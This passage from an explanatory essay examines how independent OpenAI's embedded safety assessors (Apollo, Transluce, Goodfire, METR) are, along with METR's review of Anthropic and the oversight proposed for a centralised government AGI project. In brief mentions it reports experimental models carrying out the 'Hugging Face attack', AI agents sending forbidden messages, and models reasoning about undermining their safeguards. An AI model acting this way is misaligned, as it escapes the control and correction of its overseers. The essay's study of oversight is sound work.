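| **What it may see** | Agreed models and checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to models and systems |
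| **Whom it may interview** | Staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo may suggest others | No interviews mentioned | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | No interviews mentioned |

Apollo's project is the largest, with six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical or security reasons, or to protect intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has agreed not to hide data merely because they make the company look bad. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses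 to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of an agreement between an outside assessor and an AI company. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will start six weeks of work in early December. They can ask for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public report will therefore omit results about the kind of model that has caused OpenAI the most trouble, since experimental models carried out the Hugging Face attack.

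The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee if OpenAI's executives do not resolve them. This gives the committee, which can halt a release, a source of information besides those executives, and that may do more for independence than anything made public.

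Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and supplies devices and desks. METR has previously declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations but has accepted free computing. Public accounts of the Apollo and Goodfire agreements are less clear about money.

Goodfire's role is also closer to a consultant's. It will help OpenAI find and correct unwanted behaviour during training, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. thezvi compares this to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's help may well make the models safer, but if it later had to judge whether a model was safe, it would be assessing corrections it had helped make.

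Working on the company's premises and devices also makes it harder for assessors to keep their tests private. A company that can see the tests in advance could train its model to pass them. But OpenAI has an equally good reason to watch assessors who handle its most valuable secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both evaluators and model owners need privacy, and explores cryptographic and hardware-based ways to provide it.

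### Approved interviewees and internal messages

Critics objected to the terms within days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI often approves both the assessors and the people they question. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the agreements support the criticism. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

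Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four assessors can read the messages OpenAI's staff send one another on Slack. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

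Suppose 5 of a company's 500 researchers know about a problem and an assessor interviews 20 of the 500. If the assessor chooses them at random, the chance of reaching at least one of the five is about 19 percent. If the company chooses, the chance could be zero even without bad faith, because managers tend to suggest the people they know best. A search of internal messages could find the problem even if nobody thought to mention it. An assessor who could search OpenAI's Slack might have found the team that noticed the agents' forbidden messages in May.

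The approved list could also discourage staff from coming forward. According to thezvi, the three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed had all been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and all three said the new terms made it easy for OpenAI to hide things. They are not neutral witnesses, because they are former employees in a dispute with the company. But current employees know about the dismissals, and a tester with an awkward result may not want his employer to know that he has asked to speak to an assessor.

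OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI is right to limit who can copy a valuable model, but that does not explain why an assessor should need permission to talk to someone.

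By December Apollo was complaining too. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that is accurate, Apollo may be unable to answer its four questions, which also cover testing, internal use and whether monitors could detect a model's reasoning about undermining its safeguards. Apollo could at least complain publicly, which an employee could not have done safely.

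Even full access helps little without enough people to use it. Two METR staff and a researcher from another organisation spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. Assessors who rely on AI models to examine AI models may also share some of the models' errors.

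### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had more time at Anthropic, where it investigated from 12 August to 29 October 2026 how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on staffing, computing and the performance of unreleased models. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or those models.

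METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the rate on Anthropic's index of test scores was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI.

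METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published because METR's access let it include models not yet released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. An assessor bound by Transluce's terms at OpenAI could not have published results about such models. METR also showed some independence by treating informal polls of Anthropic's staff as very weak evidence. The staff had estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive.

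Readers cannot check most of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a serious reason, since METR is worried partly about faster development elsewhere. But the pollution auditors in Gujarat became more accurate under rules that included having others repeat their readings, and outsiders cannot repeat an analysis of redacted data. A second assessor with the same access could repeat the analysis without publishing anything confidential.

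In a report published in August, Anthropic assessed the risk that AI would automate its own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low. The most significant disagreement was over Anthropic's early warning threshold, which METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed already. METR could publicly question Anthropic's classification of its own models but could not change it.

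EconoTimes reports that by early December Anthropic had delayed its next large training run until at least January 2027. The timing alone does not show that METR's review influenced the decision. McCandlish described METR's work as separate from the embedded assessors that Amodei had promised in September. Anthropic's pledge should therefore be judged, like OpenAI's, by whether its assessors can choose their interviewees, read internal messages and publish what they find.

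### What the Accord, Illinois and the EU require

OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so an auditor could not use it to stop a release that a company wanted.

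A state law that requires audits, such as the one in Illinois, can prevent a developer from refusing to be examined. But Gujarat's original scheme was also compulsory, and its auditors still reported what the factories wanted. Mandatory audits protect the auditor's judgement only if the rules also govern who chooses and pays the auditor and who checks the work. An audit requirement also does not by itself give the auditor the power to stop a model.

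The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The final version, from July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate them, in addition to the company's own tests. Exceptions include models similar to one already shown to be safe and companies that search properly but find no qualified evaluator. The Code also asks companies to make someone, such as the head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board that their risk management works.

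The Code's outside evaluators cannot stop a release either. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, so an evaluator's findings matter most if they reach the Commission in full.

### Reviewers inside a single government project

Some Americans want their government to take over the most advanced AI development. In 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of thinking. The state would then be developer, customer and overseer. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether this should happen but asks how to make such a project safer. The proposals for independent review include:

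- **A board with binding authority:** Congress would give technical experts the power to approve or refuse the training of larger models and their use inside the project.
- **Checkpoints:** before a model moved to the next stage, its developers would have to present evidence that it was safe, and the board could let it proceed only by a supermajority.
- **Pauses from below:** any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would have the final decision.
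- **A channel for dissent:** a panel, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, would have to resolve technical objections. Someone else could present the case to keep the objector anonymous.
- **Two separate checking teams:** internal auditors would examine the project's safety practices, while a different team estimated the risk of catastrophe.

On paper, these reviewers would be much stronger than OpenAI's assessors. The board would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as the project's contractors. Developers would have to show that a model was safe, whereas Columbia's engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger. A junior tester could pause a run without first persuading anyone, but the pause would soon need senior approval because, as Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges, someone could abuse this power to sabotage the project.

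The supermajority rule also favours caution. Suppose the board has five members, four of whom must approve, and each errs independently one time in ten. They would approve about 0.05 percent of dangerous models and block about 8 percent of safe ones. But all five would read a safety case written by the project's own staff, so their errors may not be independent. If one time in five they all followed a single shared judgement, with the same one-in-ten error rate, they would approve about 2 percent of dangerous models, more than forty times as many.

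The way the board would be appointed is a larger weakness. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing its members much as the United States chooses its nuclear safety commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Since the Supreme Court's decision in June 2026, a president can probably dismiss such officials at will. The president could then replace board members whose consent the project needed, while also commanding the project and the armed forces that might use its models. The Atomic Energy Commission's internal separations did not resolve a similar conflict.

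Secrecy would make outside help harder to get. Transluce can announce that OpenAI refused it access, but someone in a classified project might break the law by disclosing a similar refusal. The proposal names METR and similar organisations as sources of experts for the board, which would leave fewer outside experts to criticise it. Hastings-Woodhouse also notes that fear of retaliation has deterred federal employees from using existing dissent channels.

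The original Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. In 1945 a panel of four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the atomic bomb, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. Other project scientists objected in writing to using the bomb against Japan, without success. Their objections concerned policy more than technical safety, so the comparison is limited, but it shows why the proposed board would need more than the right to give advice.

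Auditors who answered to Congress would be the best protection, because the president does not command Congress. The Government Accountability Office already audits federal programs for Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that the office has the technical expertise for AI, so Congress would have to pay for specialists who could repeat the project's tests.

### Whether one project would have less reason to rush

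Competing companies may release models early because they expect a rival to do so. A single project could set one threshold for pausing and apply it without losing ground to a less careful company. Hastings-Woodhouse considers this a key advantage and points out that Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if such a competitor overtook it.

The theory of hierarchies and polyarchies supports the argument. Five developers who can each take a dangerous step alone form a polyarchy, in which one mistaken approval is enough for the step to be taken. If each developer wrongly approves the step 10 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. A single project with the same error rate would take it 10 percent of the time. Merging the five would therefore increase the danger only if the single project's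 error rate were more than about four times that of each developer. The advantage would be smaller if the five developers tended to make the same mistakes.

This calculation assumes that the race ends when the companies merge. If a national project provoked a rival government to build its own, and haste and secrecy made each project miss 30 percent of dangers, the chance that at least one missed a given danger and went ahead would be 51 percent, which is worse than with the five companies. The 2024 commission wanted the project in order to race, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that fear of adversaries could lead officials to tolerate a risk of catastrophe. Trump, who would have commanded such a project in 2026, opposed Amodei's call for developers to slow down.

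OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported that call, according to The Indian Express. Developers could therefore try to reduce the pressure by agreeing on limits while remaining separate companies, if competition law allowed it. Each would need to know that the others were complying, which embedded assessors could check. But thezvi observes that none of OpenAI's first four assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety commitments.
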